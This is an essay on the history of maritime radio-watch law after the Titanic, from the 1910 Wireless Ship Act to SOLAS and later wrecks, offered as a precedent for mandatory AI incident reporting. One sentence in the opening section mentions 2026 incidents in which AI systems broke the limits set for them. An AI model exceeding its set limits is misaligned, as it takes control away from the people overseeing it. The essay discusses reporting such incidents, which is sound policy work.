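# The Titanic radio watch as a model for mandatory AI incident response

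## The Titanic's distress calls and the question they raise for AI

The RMS Titanic was a British passenger liner that struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic on its first voyage, at 11.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912, and sank at 2.20 a.m. the next morning. About two thirds of the people aboard died. The ship carried a modern wireless telegraph, and its operators sent distress calls in Morse code for two hours. The steamer Californian was much closer than the ship that eventually came, but its only wireless operator was asleep. Governments afterwards required large passenger ships to keep a continuous listening watch, with a person or device on duty at every hour to receive distress calls. A duty set by law or treaty is a mandate, unlike a precaution that a company chooses to take.

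In 2026, AI developers and government testers disclosed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke the limits set for them. Governments are still working out what developers must report, to whom and how fast. The radio watch is an appealing precedent because a single disaster seems to have produced a clear and lasting duty.

Here, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it. Incident reporting means telling an authority or an affected party about an incident. Incident response means containing the incident, warning those affected, investigating and making repairs. The sinking of the Titanic was what public policy scholars call a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time.

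Whether an accident leads to a rule and whether that rule is the right one are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A disaster can quickly produce a law that addresses the wrong failure, so it matters exactly what happened on the night the Titanic sank.

### Wireless as a business

Ship wireless in 1912 was a commercial service, also useful in emergencies. All the major passenger liners had transmitters by that year, according to the radio historian Thomas White's *Radio at Sea (1891-1922)*. In *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*, given to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry in London, the inventor whose company equipped the Titanic describes a set that the company owned and ran under contract with the shipping line. The company also employed the operators, who signed on with each ship so that the captain could give them orders.

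Most of their traffic was private and business messages for passengers. Company rules ranked distress calls first, followed by government messages, navigation messages and ordinary correspondence. This ranking helped only if somebody heard the call, and whether anybody was listening depended on the size of the ship. The larger liners carried two operators, one of whom always had the headphones on. A ship with one operator had a watch only while he was awake. A Marconi circular told lone operators to listen for half an hour in every two hours, "when not taking rest".

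Harold Cottam was the only wireless operator on the Cunard liner Carpathia. In the United States Senate Inquiry's *Testimony of Harold T. Cottam*, he said that he had no set hours and that neither the British government nor the Marconi company required him to be at his post at night when out at sea. He usually went to bed around midnight. Cyril Evans of the Californian usually stopped work at about 11.30 p.m. John Durrant, the only operator on the Mount Temple, said in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of John Durrant* that he never went to bed before 1 a.m. The number of ships that could hear a call at 12.15 a.m. therefore depended on when a few operators went to bed.

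This kind of failure was already known. White notes that when the Merida sank in 1911, a couple of hours passed before any other operator was awake to hear its call. Shipowners also had little incentive to prevent such failures. The Titanic had two operators and kept a continuous watch, but that did not make other ships listen. The Californian's owners would have had to pay a second operator, who would mostly have protected people aboard other ships.

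### The ice warnings

Wireless had already carried several warnings to the Titanic that day. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the London investigation, traced five of them in *Messages Received*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, and Evans sent a sixth.

| Titanic's time | Sender | What became of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 a.m. | Caronia | Captain Smith acknowledged it and showed it to his second officer |
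| 1.42 p.m. | Baltic | Smith acknowledged it and gave it to the line's managing director, who kept it until 7.15 p.m. |
| About 1.45 p.m. | Amerika | Meant for Washington by relay; apparently never left the wireless room |
| 7.30 p.m. | Californian | Overheard on its way to another ship; an operator said he took it to the bridge |
| 9.40 p.m. | Mesaba | Apparently never left the wireless room |
| About 11.00 p.m. | Californian | The Titanic's operator replied "Keep out" |

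The Mesaba's message described heavy pack ice and many large bergs in the immediate area. Mersey thought the Titanic's operator, busy since 8 p.m. with passengers' telegrams, had probably missed its importance and put it aside. Operators did not take "Keep out" as an insult. Evans's signal was so strong at close range that it drowned out the faint one from Cape Race, the shore station then exchanging messages with the Titanic. Evans had also left his position out of his message.

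Mersey said that the Mesaba's warning would "perhaps" have affected the navigation, but he did not blame the collision on these lapses. Even without it, the captain and three of his officers knew they were entering a region of ice, and they kept up a speed of about 22 knots.

### From the collision to the rescue

The times that follow are ships' times. Each ship set its clocks by the sun, so times from different ships can disagree by several minutes.

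The Titanic's officers took 15 to 20 minutes to realise how serious the damage was. At 12.15 a.m. the ship's operators sent CQD, the Marconi company's distress signal, and Cape Race and several steamships heard it. By 12.25 an officer had worked out a position, and the operators sent the message "Come at once, we have struck a berg." They were still transmitting at 2.17, three minutes before the ship sank, according to *Means taken to Procure Assistance*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry.

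Cottam caught the call on the Carpathia partly by luck. He had taken his coat off and was about to go to bed, but he kept his headphones on because he was waiting for a reply from another ship, the Parisian. None came, and he switched to the station at Cape Cod, which was sending messages for the Titanic. He spent seven or eight minutes copying some down to pass on in the morning. Then, on his own initiative, he called the Titanic to ask whether its operator knew about them, and the operator answered with a distress call. Cottam told the United States Senate Inquiry that he reported it to his captain within a couple of minutes.

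The captain, Arthur Rostron, remembered his operator unlacing his boots at the time, which differs slightly from Cottam's account. Both men agreed that the margin was narrow. Rostron told the United States Senate Inquiry that ten minutes later Cottam might have been in bed, and he called it "absolutely providential".

Rostron learned of the call at 12.35 by his own clock, when the Carpathia was 58 miles from the position given. He turned the ship round at once and only then asked Cottam whether he was sure. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Testimony of Arthur H. Rostron* lists his many orders, including an extra watch of stokers, a doctor in each dining room, blankets at the gangways, boats swung out ready, and canvas bags for hoisting children aboard. The Carpathia steamed among icebergs for the last hour or more, stopped at about 4 a.m. and picked up its first lifeboat at 4.10, nearly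 two hours after the sinking. The boats were scattered over four or five miles, and the crew took until 8 a.m. to collect everyone.

Rostron's crew took 712 people from the boats, one of whom soon died. *Numbers Saved*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, lists 711 survivors out of 2,201 people aboard, which means 1,490 died. Other counts put the dead slightly above 1,500.

### The ship that did not come

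The Californian had stopped for the night at the edge of an ice field. Its radio operator, Evans, had been working since 7 a.m., apart from meals. At 11.30 p.m., ten minutes before the collision, he hung up his headphones and went to bed. He explained in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Cyril F. Evans* that the detector, the part that made signals audible, needed winding and had stopped. At about a quarter past twelve, just as the Titanic's first call was going out, the Californian's third officer came in for a chat. By his own account, he put the headphones to his ears. He would have heard nothing with the detector stopped, and he switched off the light and shut the door.

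From about 12.45 until 1.45 a.m. the Titanic's crew fired some eight white rockets. Herbert Stone, the second officer of the Californian, watched them with an apprentice. At about 1.10 Stone reported five rockets to his captain, Stanley Lord, through a speaking tube. Lord asked whether they were company signals, with which ships identified themselves, and told Stone to keep signalling with the Morse lamp. Nobody answered the lamp. According to the apprentice, Stone remarked that a ship was not going to fire rockets at sea for nothing. Just after 2 a.m. Stone sent the apprentice to tell the captain that they had now seen eight, and at 2.40 he called down to say that the ship had disappeared. Lord later remembered hearing about only one rocket.

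Nobody woke Evans until about 5.40 a.m. He put on the headphones, and within about five minutes other ships had told him that the Titanic was sinking and where. He agreed that he could have done the same at any time in the night if somebody had asked him to.

### Where the two alarms failed

An alarm helps only if someone detects the danger and sends a warning, and someone else receives the warning and acts on it.

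The first step went tolerably well, although 35 of the ship's last 160 minutes had passed before the first CQD. Sending went about as well as it could have, and the Carpathia carried out the last step superbly. The call failed mainly at the "receive" step. Many stations heard it, but most were too far away to help, and nobody was listening on the Californian. Evans told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that a second operator taking over at 11.30 would have heard the call, and that no device existed to wake a sleeping operator. Older sets had included something of the kind, but it had proved unreliable.

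With the rockets, the failure was at the "act" stage. Two men saw and counted them, and the captain was told more than once. In incident-reporting terms, the report was made, but the response was a signal lamp. However, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in *RMS "Titanic" Reappraisal of Evidence Relating to SS "Californian"* (1992), concluded that Lord was probably too deeply asleep to take in what he heard, and that the message "simply did not get through". If so, the failure to act included a smaller failure to receive, because the message reached the ship but not the person who had to decide, much like the Mesaba's warning, which lay in the Titanic's wireless room.

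Fewer people might have died if the Californian's radio operator had been awake. Mersey put the Californian no more than eight to ten miles from the Titanic, and wrote in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Circumstances in Connection with the SS Californian* that prompt action might have saved "many if not all" of the dead. He concluded that the ship Lord's officers were watching was the Titanic because it stopped at 11.40 and seemed to fire eight rockets at the right times, and because no other known vessel fitted.

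The 1992 investigators disagreed about how far the Californian was from the Titanic. The inspector first appointed to the case thought the distance was five to seven miles. The deputy chief inspector, whose conclusions the branch adopted, thought it was 17 to 20. His best argument was that the Californian's crew had a ship in view from about 11 p.m., yet nobody on the Titanic saw any ship until well after the collision. He thought a third vessel probably lay between them. If he was right about the distance, the Californian would have arrived after the sinking even if it had responded to the rockets, and would have picked up survivors as the Carpathia did. Both men agreed that Lord's officers saw the Titanic's rockets and that the Californian's response was inadequate.

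The Californian undoubtedly missed the distress calls, but neither estimate settles how many lives a continuous watch would have saved. An operator awake at 12.15 would have given Lord half an hour more than the rockets did. At its full speed of 12½ to 13 knots, the Californian would have taken about 80 minutes to cover 17 miles, so even on the longer estimate it might have arrived before the Titanic sank. But that assumes a clear run through ice and the right destination, and the position in the distress calls was about 13 miles from where explorers found the wreck in 1985. Lord would have needed the wireless to know that the matter was urgent and the rockets to know which way to steer.

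These facts could have led to several rules. Marconi told the inquiry that two operators were "the only reliable plan at present", but he was also testing an alarm bell that a long radio signal would ring. Either measure would have dealt with a sleeping operator, but neither would have made the rockets Stone saw easier to interpret. International rules in 1912 let a ship in distress fire rockets of any colour, so white ones could pass for something routine. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch thought that Stone would surely have acted if distress rockets had been a distinct colour, and governments did not agree on one until 1948.

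## Official documents: how the radio watch became law, 1909–1914

The continuous listening watch became law in the United States on 23 July 1912, 14 weeks after the Titanic sank. Congress acted quickly, but work on the problem had begun before the disaster. A senator had introduced a bill for such a watch the previous December, and the officials who enforced an older radio law had already noticed that most operators on coastal ships slept through the night. Governments had also set the date of an international radio conference well before the Titanic sailed.

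### Wireless by choice, then by law

The first international rules for ship wireless were largely meant to prevent a monopoly. The German government invited other countries to negotiate in 1903, and in November 1906 they signed the Berlin Radiotelegraphic Convention. It obliged shore and ship stations to exchange messages whatever make of equipment they used, so that no company could shut out its rivals' customers. Stations had to answer distress calls and give them absolute priority. Wireless operators on ships needed a government certificate, which required them to send and receive 20 words a minute.

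These rules did not require any ship to carry wireless equipment or an operator, according to Eugene Chamberlain's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (1911). Chamberlain ran the US government bureau in charge of merchant shipping, and his reports are the best record of how the American law developed.

In January 1909 another liner rammed the Republic in fog off Nantucket. The Republic's operator called for help by wireless, and nearly everyone on both ships survived. But Chamberlain recalled that personal messages from shore had threatened to interfere with the distress signals and waste the ship's dwindling power.

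Seventeen months later the US Congress passed *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), usually called the Wireless Ship Act. From 1 July 1911, an ocean-going passenger steamer with 50 or more people aboard, including crew, could not leave an American port without a working radio that could reach 100 miles. The law applied to foreign ships too, but not to steamers that ran only between ports less than 200 miles apart. A captain who broke the law faced a fine of up to $5,000. The radio had to be "in charge of a person skilled in the use of such apparatus", but the law required only one such person, set no listening hours and did not require backup power.

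Chamberlain's three inspectors covered the whole coastline and found few violations in the first three months. An operator on the Lexington went for a trolley ride in Savannah, and the ship sailed for Philadelphia without him. A grand jury indicted the captain of a British cargo steamer that had no wireless, after four well-known residents of Baltimore signed on as crew at a shilling a month. The inspectors also checked the Californian during the act's first year. It had the one operator the act required, but the act did not require a continuous watch, so he was free to go to bed at 11.30.

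### What officials knew before April 1912

Chamberlain submitted his 1911 report on 18 November, five months before the sinking. In a short passage on operators' watches, he wrote that the benefit of radio was lost if the operator was not at his post when another ship called. The best transatlantic liners already carried two or more operators, but on passenger ships along the American coast, almost all the operators were asleep between midnight and 6 a.m. His inspectors were discussing remedies with the shipowners, and he expected them to agree on a reasonable one soon.

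He also explained that the government should concern itself with ships' radios because a radio and a skilled operator protect people on other ships as well as their own, while sound boilers and good fire pumps protect only the people on board. He described this weak incentive, which was behind the Californian's single operator, in an official report while the Titanic was still under construction.

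Even so, Chamberlain did not ask for the law that Congress eventually passed. He thought small passenger steamers could not be expected to carry more than one certified operator, and he preferred to spend a year or two enforcing the existing act before anyone extended it to more ships.

The steamship Prinz Joachim ran aground in November 1911. In his next *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (1912), Chamberlain credited the stranding with creating support for two operators and a constant watch. The bill of 14 December 1911 would have required every ocean steamship carrying 100 or more passengers to have two operators from 1 July 1912.

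### The two inquiries

The *United States Senate Inquiry*, issued in May 1912, recommended, among other measures, an operator on duty day and night, a telephone, voice tube or messenger between the wireless room and the bridge, and backup power that would last until the wireless room was under water. It also recommended stopping amateurs from interfering with ships' radio traffic. A further proposal, which concerned rockets like those the Californian's officers had watched, would have made it an offence to fire rockets at sea for any purpose except to signal distress.

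Lord Mersey signed the British recommendations on 30 July, a week after the American watch became law. His *Report of a Formal Investigation* (1912) called for wireless on foreign-going passenger and emigrant steamships, with enough trained operators for "a continuous service by night and day". The recommendation did not cover steamers carrying only cargo, as the Californian was that night. He also wanted the government to remind captains that an act of 1911 already made it an offence not to help a ship in distress when they could. His last recommendation was an international conference on ship safety.

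Both inquiries, then, asked for a continuous watch. They had much less to offer on the Californian's weak response to the rockets.

### The American watch law

On 23 July the U.S. Congress (1912) rewrote the first section of the Wireless Ship Act. At least two skilled people now had to be in charge of the radio, with one "on duty at all times" while the ship was under way. The mandatory continuous watch in American law began with this requirement.

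Congress extended the act to cargo steamers, to ships on the Great Lakes, and to ships licensed to carry 50 or more people, even if they had fewer aboard. Instead of a second operator, cargo ships could use a cheaper option, a crew member certified as able to recognise distress calls who could help keep the watch. Chamberlain expected this person to listen only for danger and to wake the operator when necessary.

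The new law also required efficient communication between the radio room and the bridge. Chamberlain said this would let the captain make sure that somebody was on watch and let the operator pass on a warning at once. This might have helped with the Mesaba's ice warning.

The backup power rule had less to do with the Titanic, whose wireless kept working almost until the ship sank. Members of Congress considered requiring six hours of power at a range of 80 miles but chose four hours at 100 miles. They reasoned that a badly damaged ship was more likely to stay afloat for four hours than for six, and that the distress call should reach as many ships as possible at the start.

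A captain who wilfully failed to enforce the watch at sea faced a penalty of $100. The old fine of up to $5,000 still applied to leaving port in breach of the act.

### The London radio convention

Delegates met in London in June 1912, soon after the disaster, to revise the Berlin convention. The meeting had been planned before the ship sank, and Chamberlain's 1911 report had already given its opening date as 4 June 1912.

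*Radio Communication Laws of the United States and the International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1914) includes the rules the delegates agreed on, which sorted ship stations into three groups. Stations with constant service had to have an operator listening whenever the ship was under way. Those with limited service had to listen during their opening hours and for the first ten minutes of every other hour. The rest had no regular duty to listen. Each government decided which group a ship belonged to and recorded the group in its licence.

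The London convention defined a continuous watch but did not say which ships had to keep one or require any ship to carry a radio. Ships in the constant-service group needed at least two operators with first-class certificates and an emergency set that could run for six hours and reach 80 miles, the same figures Congress considered and rejected. Governments could punish violations by withdrawing an operator's certificate or a ship's licence.

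The ten-minute rule was a sensible compromise. The Titanic's operators sent distress calls for two hours, so an operator who listened for the first ten minutes of each hour would have heard them within about 50 minutes of the first call. But somebody would have had to wake him every hour through the night, and a ship that went down in half an hour could have sunk between two listening periods.

### Which text imposed the watch

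Popular accounts often wrongly credit the watch to the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress passed three weeks after the July amendment. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, for example, describes the Act as the law that made all ships keep a constant radio alert for distress signals. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Radio Act of 1912* contains the same mistake.

The Radio Act of 13 August (U.S. Congress, 1912) required stations and operators to have a federal licence. It gave distress calls right of way, and anyone who sent a false one risked a fine of $2,500 or five years in prison. A licensed person had to be in charge whenever a set was in use, but the Act did not require ships to keep their sets on. Only shore stations open to the public had a regular listening duty. They had to listen on one particular wavelength for at least two minutes, at intervals of "not less than fifteen minutes",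 which taken literally puts no upper limit on the gap.

| | Wireless Ship Act, June 1910 | Amendment, July 1912 | Radio Act, August 1912 | London convention, July 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ocean passenger steamers leaving US ports with 50 or more people | Ocean and Great Lakes steamers leaving US ports with, or licensed for, 50 or more people | Private and commercial radio stations under US jurisdiction | Ships with radio under member countries' flags |
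| Listening at sea | No set hours | Continuous | No duty for ships | Continuous, partial or none, as each government decided |
| Operators | One | Two; cargo ships could use one and a trained crew member | A licensed person whenever the set was in use | At least two on ships with constant service |
| Backup power | None | Four hours, 100 miles | None | Six hours; 80 miles for constant service, 50 for limited service |
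| Main penalties | Up to $5,000 | $100 for neglecting the watch; up to $5,000 for leaving port in breach | Up to $500 for operating without a licence; $100 or $25 for breaking the regulations | Loss of certificate or licence |
| In force | 1 July 1911 | 1 October 1912; Great Lakes 1 April 1913; ocean cargo ships 1 July 1913 | 13 December 1912 | 1 July 1913 |

The radio watch came from bill S. 3815, which the government's catalogue of publications lists as *Wireless telegraphy* (1912). Another bill, S. 6412, became the Radio Act. The Senate inquiry's report may have helped cause the confusion between the two, because its demand for an operator on duty at all times comes just before its recommendation to pass S. 6412.

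In August 1914 the House of Commons was still debating whether to make British ships carry wireless at all, so other accounts that credit a British act of 1913 cannot be right either.

### What the watch cost, and who objected

A ship's radio operator in the United States usually started on $30 a month in 1911. The wireless company paid this wage out of the rental it charged the shipping line, often adding a share of the message fees, and the ship provided board and lodging. At that rate, a second operator cost about $360 a year plus his keep. Chamberlain counted 540 ships equipped under the act in 1912. Even if every ship had needed an extra operator, the starting wages would have totaled less than $200,000 a year. This figure is rough, since more than half of the ships were foreign and some already had two operators, but it suggests that the watch was cheap compared with what it protected.

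The $100 penalty was also small, a little more than three months of a second operator's starting wage. The captain was liable for it, although the owner saved money by not hiring one.

By Chamberlain's account, American shipowners mostly cooperated. Owners of cargo steamers began to install radios and hire operators months before the law required it. Great Lakes owners asked Congress to include them, though the law would affect few of their ships because no cargo boat on the Lakes had a crew of 50 and most passenger steamers there made runs of less than 200 miles. Chamberlain was describing the success of a law he enforced, so he may have made the industry sound more willing than it was.

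Some shipping lines did more than the old law required. Harold Cottam was the only operator on the Carpathia in April 1912, but the ship list in Chamberlain's 1912 report shows two, so the ship's owners had presumably hired another. The same list shows no second operator on the Californian, though its individual entries are undated.

British owners were warier. In April 1912 the British government appointed an advisory committee of shipping representatives, which reported on 24 July. The committee accepted the main features of the American act of 1910, which required a single operator. But it thought the public should pay if Parliament forced cargo ships to carry wireless for the good of the community. This followed from the same fact that Chamberlain had used to justify inspection. Much of the benefit of a radio goes to people on other ships, so an owner can reasonably ask why he should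 bear the whole cost.

The committee's other objection was to the Marconi company. Marconi's patents made buying from anyone else risky, and the committee thought it unfair for Parliament to make shipowners buy from a monopoly that could charge what it liked. The committee wanted a free market first, or some other guarantee of reasonable prices.

They had good reason to worry. In late 1911 the United Wireless company had equipped 438 vessels and did far more business with ships under the American act than any competitor. Within a year, after it lost in the patent courts and ran into financial trouble, Marconi's American company had absorbed it. Chamberlain wrote that Marconi now supplied practically all the ship radios and operators in the United States. The government could limit the price of a message but not the rent for a set, while Congress was requiring more ships to have sets and hire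 more operators.

Marconi's company stood to gain when he recommended two operators to the British inquiry, though he may well have been right. The company had also accepted the 1910 act's rule on exchanging messages with rival systems, but reserved its right to sue over patents.

Enforcement cost the government little. In the year to June 1912, the three inspectors made 2,207 inspections for about $7,000. They found some ships about to sail with radios that did not work at all. When Congress expanded the law, it raised the budget for all radio enforcement to about $38,000 a year. Equipment and trained operators were harder to find than money, so Chamberlain's department sometimes had to be lenient, especially about backup power, until suppliers caught up.

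### The 1914 convention and the war

The international conference Mersey had recommended met in London from November 1913 to January 1914. Delegates from 13 countries signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS, on 20 January 1914. Mersey presided, and Chamberlain was one of the American delegates. The British delegation included Sir Norman Hill, the president of the shipping advisory committee, according to the treaty text the Swedish government published as *Internationell konvention rörande betryggande av säkerheten för människoliv till sjöss* (1914).

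SOLAS filled the gap left by the radio convention. It required merchant ships on international voyages to have a radio if they carried 50 or more people, whether passengers or crew, as the shipping magazine Marine Review (1914) reported. First- and second-class ships also had to keep a continuous watch, according to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. The signatories promised to make the regulations needed to carry out SOLAS, which left enforcement to national law. The Spectator (1914) was impressed that so many governments had agreed on such a technical subject in two months.

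Britain's bill to carry out the convention passed the Commons on 5 August 1914, the day after the country entered the First World War. Under the wireless clause, recorded in Hansard (1914), the official record of Parliament, British ships carrying 50 or more people would need a radio and certified "operators and watchers". Breaking the rule could cost the captain or owner up to £500. The clause left the hours of listening and the number of operators to later government rules, and the duty could not begin until at least six months after the government had made them. The minister in charge also promised a further provision to delay these parts of the act, after "consultation and agreement with the shipping interests".

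Britain ratified SOLAS on 30 December 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, attached a declaration that Britain might put off enforcing some provisions until after the war. The Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it too, but most of the other signatories were at war and did not.

The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* gives 1 July 1915 as the formal date the convention came into force, though many accounts say it never did. The agreement fell far short of what the delegates had planned. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United States had signed without ratifying, and Britain had reserved the right to wait. On the Atlantic, the American act probably mattered more during these years, because it applied to ships of any flag that sailed from an American port.

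### What the Titanic changed

Much of this would have happened without the disaster. The London radio conference was already scheduled. A predecessor of the Radio Act had passed the Senate unanimously in June 1910, and congressional committees were working on a new version before the Senate ratified the Berlin convention on 3 April 1912, 12 days before the Titanic sank. The United States needed such a law to meet its obligations under that treaty.

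SOLAS was the clearest result of the sinking, since there is no sign of a general conference on ship safety before the Titanic sank. The disaster also seems to have changed the British government's mind. A bill modelled on the American act had failed in the Commons by late 1911 because the government would not support it, but by November 1912 the government had announced its own bill. More than two years after the sinking, the promised statute was still not in operation.

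It is harder to say what would have happened to the American watch. According to Chamberlain, Congress had taken up the legislation in December and January and "advanced far toward enactment" before the disaster. American delegates then took it to London, where he thought it contributed greatly to the safety rules in the new radio convention. If he was right, a bill that began with the stranding of the Prinz Joachim influenced the international rules. Chamberlain wrote this afterward and was keen to praise Congress's foresight, but his report from the previous November shows that officials already saw sleeping operators as a problem to fix.

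The two-operator bill was already moving before the Titanic sank, but the disaster probably made its passage much more certain. Without the sinking, the bill could easily have been delayed like the radio bill that the Senate passed unanimously in June 1910, which reached the House too late in the session and had to wait two more years. The risk would have grown once owners of smaller ships worked out what the two-operator bill would cost them. The disaster did not speed up the start of the duty, which took effect three months after the 1 July 1912 date in the sponsors' draft.

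The draft and the law differed most in which ships they covered. The December bill applied to ocean steamships with 100 or more passengers, many of which were liners that already had two operators. The July act applied to ships with 50 or more people, counting the crew, and eventually to cargo steamers. Chamberlain did not record exactly when Congress made this change, so the Titanic disaster may not fully explain it, but the timing and the Senate inquiry's call for a constant watch make it the most likely cause. The December bill would not have covered the Californian, a cargo steamer with few passenger berths, so its only operator could still have gone to bed.

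## The record at sea: whether the watch lasted and saved lives

Shipwrecks in the two decades after 1912 tested the new listening duty, though some were much better tests than others. A continuous watch fixes only the "receive" step of an alarm, so it doesn't help when the crew in trouble calls too late or every other ship is too far away.

### Two prompt calls

The emigrant ship Volturno left Rotterdam on 2 October 1913 with 657 people aboard, according to The Spectator's *The Volturno* (1913). A week later it caught fire in mid-Atlantic. The captain of the Cunard liner Carmania said in press reports transcribed by Old Mersey Times that he heard about the fire at around 8 a.m. and turned towards the ship at once. Other steamers came too, but the sea was too rough for a mass rescue that day. The Carmania then used its wireless again, to summon an oil tanker, which arrived around daybreak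 as the wind was dropping and poured oil on the water to calm the waves. Boats from the smaller liners took off 521 people.

Those figures imply 136 deaths. The Independent's *A Tragedy on the High Seas* (1913) counted ten rescue steamers and called the rescue the most impressive demonstration yet of the value of wireless. The rescue is a weaker argument for the continuous watch, because the Carmania received the news at breakfast time, when a ship's only operator would probably have been on duty anyway.

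The Empress of Ireland was a harder test. The liner sank within 15 minutes after a collier struck it in the St Lawrence estuary on 29 May 1914. The Canadian Museum of History's *The fog bell of the Empress of Ireland* puts the toll at 1,012 of the 1,477 people aboard. The collision happened at about two in the morning, an hour at which Chamberlain had found almost every operator on the American coast asleep. This time, operators at a Marconi station ashore were listening and heard the call, and two Canadian government steamers, the Eureka and the Lady Evelyn, went out to help. The official report, available online from the Titanic Inquiry Project, has separate sections on the operators afloat, the operators ashore and the two steamers.

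The Empress of Ireland sank before either steamer arrived, and only the collier that had hit it was close enough to pick up many survivors. About 31% of the people aboard lived, almost the same share as on the Titanic, even though the Empress's call reached people who were awake and close by. Still, an operator following the London convention's ten-minute rule could easily have missed the call.

### Two late calls

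The British liner Vestris sank off Virginia on 12 November 1928, killing more than 100 of the roughly 325 people aboard. The ship had been leaning to one side since the previous day, but its crew did not send an SOS until about 10 a.m., some four hours before it sank.

*Fear Among Passengers*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, includes a passenger's affidavit that there had been intense fear aboard for over two hours before the SOS, while stewards assured people that there was no danger. The captain may have believed he had more time. His chief engineer testified that as late as 11 a.m. he had told the captain the pumps could keep the ship afloat for another six hours, by which time the captain expected American destroyers to have arrived, as Time's *Catastrophe* reported. The federal prosecutor in New York seized all the radio messages between the captain and his employers,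 presumably to find out whether the company had influenced the timing of the SOS. In another report of the New York hearings, Papers Past's *Wreck of the Vestris*, the headline reported that a steamer's offer of help had been declined.

It is unclear whether the delay caused any deaths. At the British government's inquiry, counsel for the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, said that an earlier SOS would probably not have made a difference, according to Papers Past's *Sinking of the Vestris*. He may have been right about a short delay. The captain expected the destroyers at about 5 p.m., so a call three hours earlier would have brought them at around the time the ship went down. A call the evening before could have brought them well before it sank. The inquiry's report, as summarised in *Vestris Disaster* on Trove, Australia's newspaper archive, found that the ship had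 been overloaded, which a radio rule could not have corrected.

The Morro Castle is a clearer case. This American liner burned off the New Jersey coast on 8 September 1934, on its way from Havana to New York. Its captain had died suddenly the evening before, and the first officer, William Warms, had been in command for about seven hours when the fire broke out. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *"Morro Castle" and "Mohawk" Investigations* (1935) allows a fairly exact timetable, largely because a cadet in the engine room wrote down the signals from the bridge while watching the clock.

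| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.30 to 2.45 a.m. | A watchman tells the bridge that smoke is coming from a ventilator |
| About 2.56 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 3.18 | The radio operators send a general call to stand by |
| 3.24 | They send the SOS |
| 3.29 | The lights fail in the engine room |
| About 3.31 | The engines stop |

The SOS therefore went out 28 minutes after the fire alarm and at least 39 minutes after the first report of smoke. George Rogers, the ship's chief radio operator, testified that he was woken 30 minutes before he was ordered to send it, according to Papers Past's *Scene in Wireless Room*. Listening watches on other ships could not have helped during that half hour because there was no distress call to hear.

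This delay very probably increased the death toll. The fire cut the passengers off from the main stairways, so they gathered on the open decks at the stern. Smoke and heat gradually forced many of them to jump, some while the propellers may still have been turning. Those who stayed aboard until other ships' lifeboats arrived climbed into them, or jumped and were quickly picked up. Had help arrived half an hour sooner, more people would still have been on deck. Star (Christchurch)'s *Morro Castle* (1934) reported that the government's inspectors listed the delayed SOS among the causes of the deaths, along with the delay in sounding the fire alarm and the rapid spread of the fire. The committee's figures were 424 saved, 114 dead and 10 missing, while Time's *Transport Post Mortem* gave 134 dead.

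The Titanic's officers had also let 35 minutes pass before their first distress call, but their ship sank slowly enough that the call was still useful. The watch rule set no deadline for sending a distress call and left the decision entirely to a captain who might be hoping to save his ship without help.

The Morro Castle had also complied with the existing rules, and had lifeboat places for 816 people with only 548 aboard. Its cabins had automatic heat detectors, but the writing room, where the fire started, did not, on the theory that somebody would always notice a fire in such a public place. Like relying on a single radio operator, this worked only while people were up, and it was half past two in the morning. The fire drills were perfunctory, partly because some fire stations were in the passengers' part of the ship and the crew were not to disturb them. Warms kept the ship at full speed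 into the wind for some time after the first report, which fanned the flames. The committee blamed the "human element" and found that the shipping line had never given its captains any written instructions.

Four months later the same shipping line lost the Mohawk, and 45 people died. The ship's steering gear had frozen, so an officer on the bridge was using a signalling dial to send orders to an engineer at the stern. The officer used "starboard" to mean the direction of the rudder. The engineer received the order but apparently took it to mean the direction of the helm, which was the opposite under the older convention. He turned the ship into the path of another vessel.

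### The Eastland and its lifeboats

The watch did no obvious harm beyond its cost. By contrast, the demand for more lifeboats after the Titanic disaster may have contributed to one of the worst accidents in American shipping.

On the morning of 24 July 1915, the excursion steamer Eastland was loading about 2,500 passengers in the Chicago River for a company picnic. It began to lean away from the dock, recovered, leaned again and rolled onto its side while still tied up. *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015) puts the death toll at 844. The ship went over too quickly for anyone to launch the boats and rafts.

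The argument that the lifeboats themselves were to blame for the Eastland disaster comes mainly from the transport historian George Hilton, whose 1995 book is the most detailed study of the wreck. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* summarises his argument. Hilton focused on the ship's metacentric height, the distance from its centre of gravity up to the metacentre, a point set by the hull's shape. When a ship leans slightly, the force that pushes it upright is proportional to this height. Hilton thought a ship like the Eastland should have had a metacentric height of two to four feet when fully loaded. Successive alterations had left it with four inches, so it resisted a slight lean with a sixth or less of the normal force.

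The higher a weight is placed on a ship, the more it reduces the ship's stability. If a ship's total weight after loading is W, then adding a weight w at a height h above the old centre of gravity raises that centre by wh/W. Ten tons placed 30 feet up therefore reduce stability as much as 30 tons placed ten feet up. The Eastland originally had six lifeboats. By July 1915 it had 11, plus 37 rafts of about 1,100 pounds each, and Christensen notes that all the extra weight was on the top deck.

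The rules led to this result indirectly. In April 1912 the federal inspection service began to base the required lifeboat space on the number of passengers instead of the ship's tonnage. The Eastland's limit fell from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the following season. In March 1915 President Wilson signed the Seamen's Act, which required still more boats but was not due to take effect until November. The owners feared a further cut to their passenger limit, so in early July, before the Act required them to do anything, they added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing 10 to 14 tons. An inspector then raised the limit to 2,570, including 70 crew. Under the rules, owners who carried more boats could sell more tickets, and both the boats and the extra passengers made the Eastland less stable.

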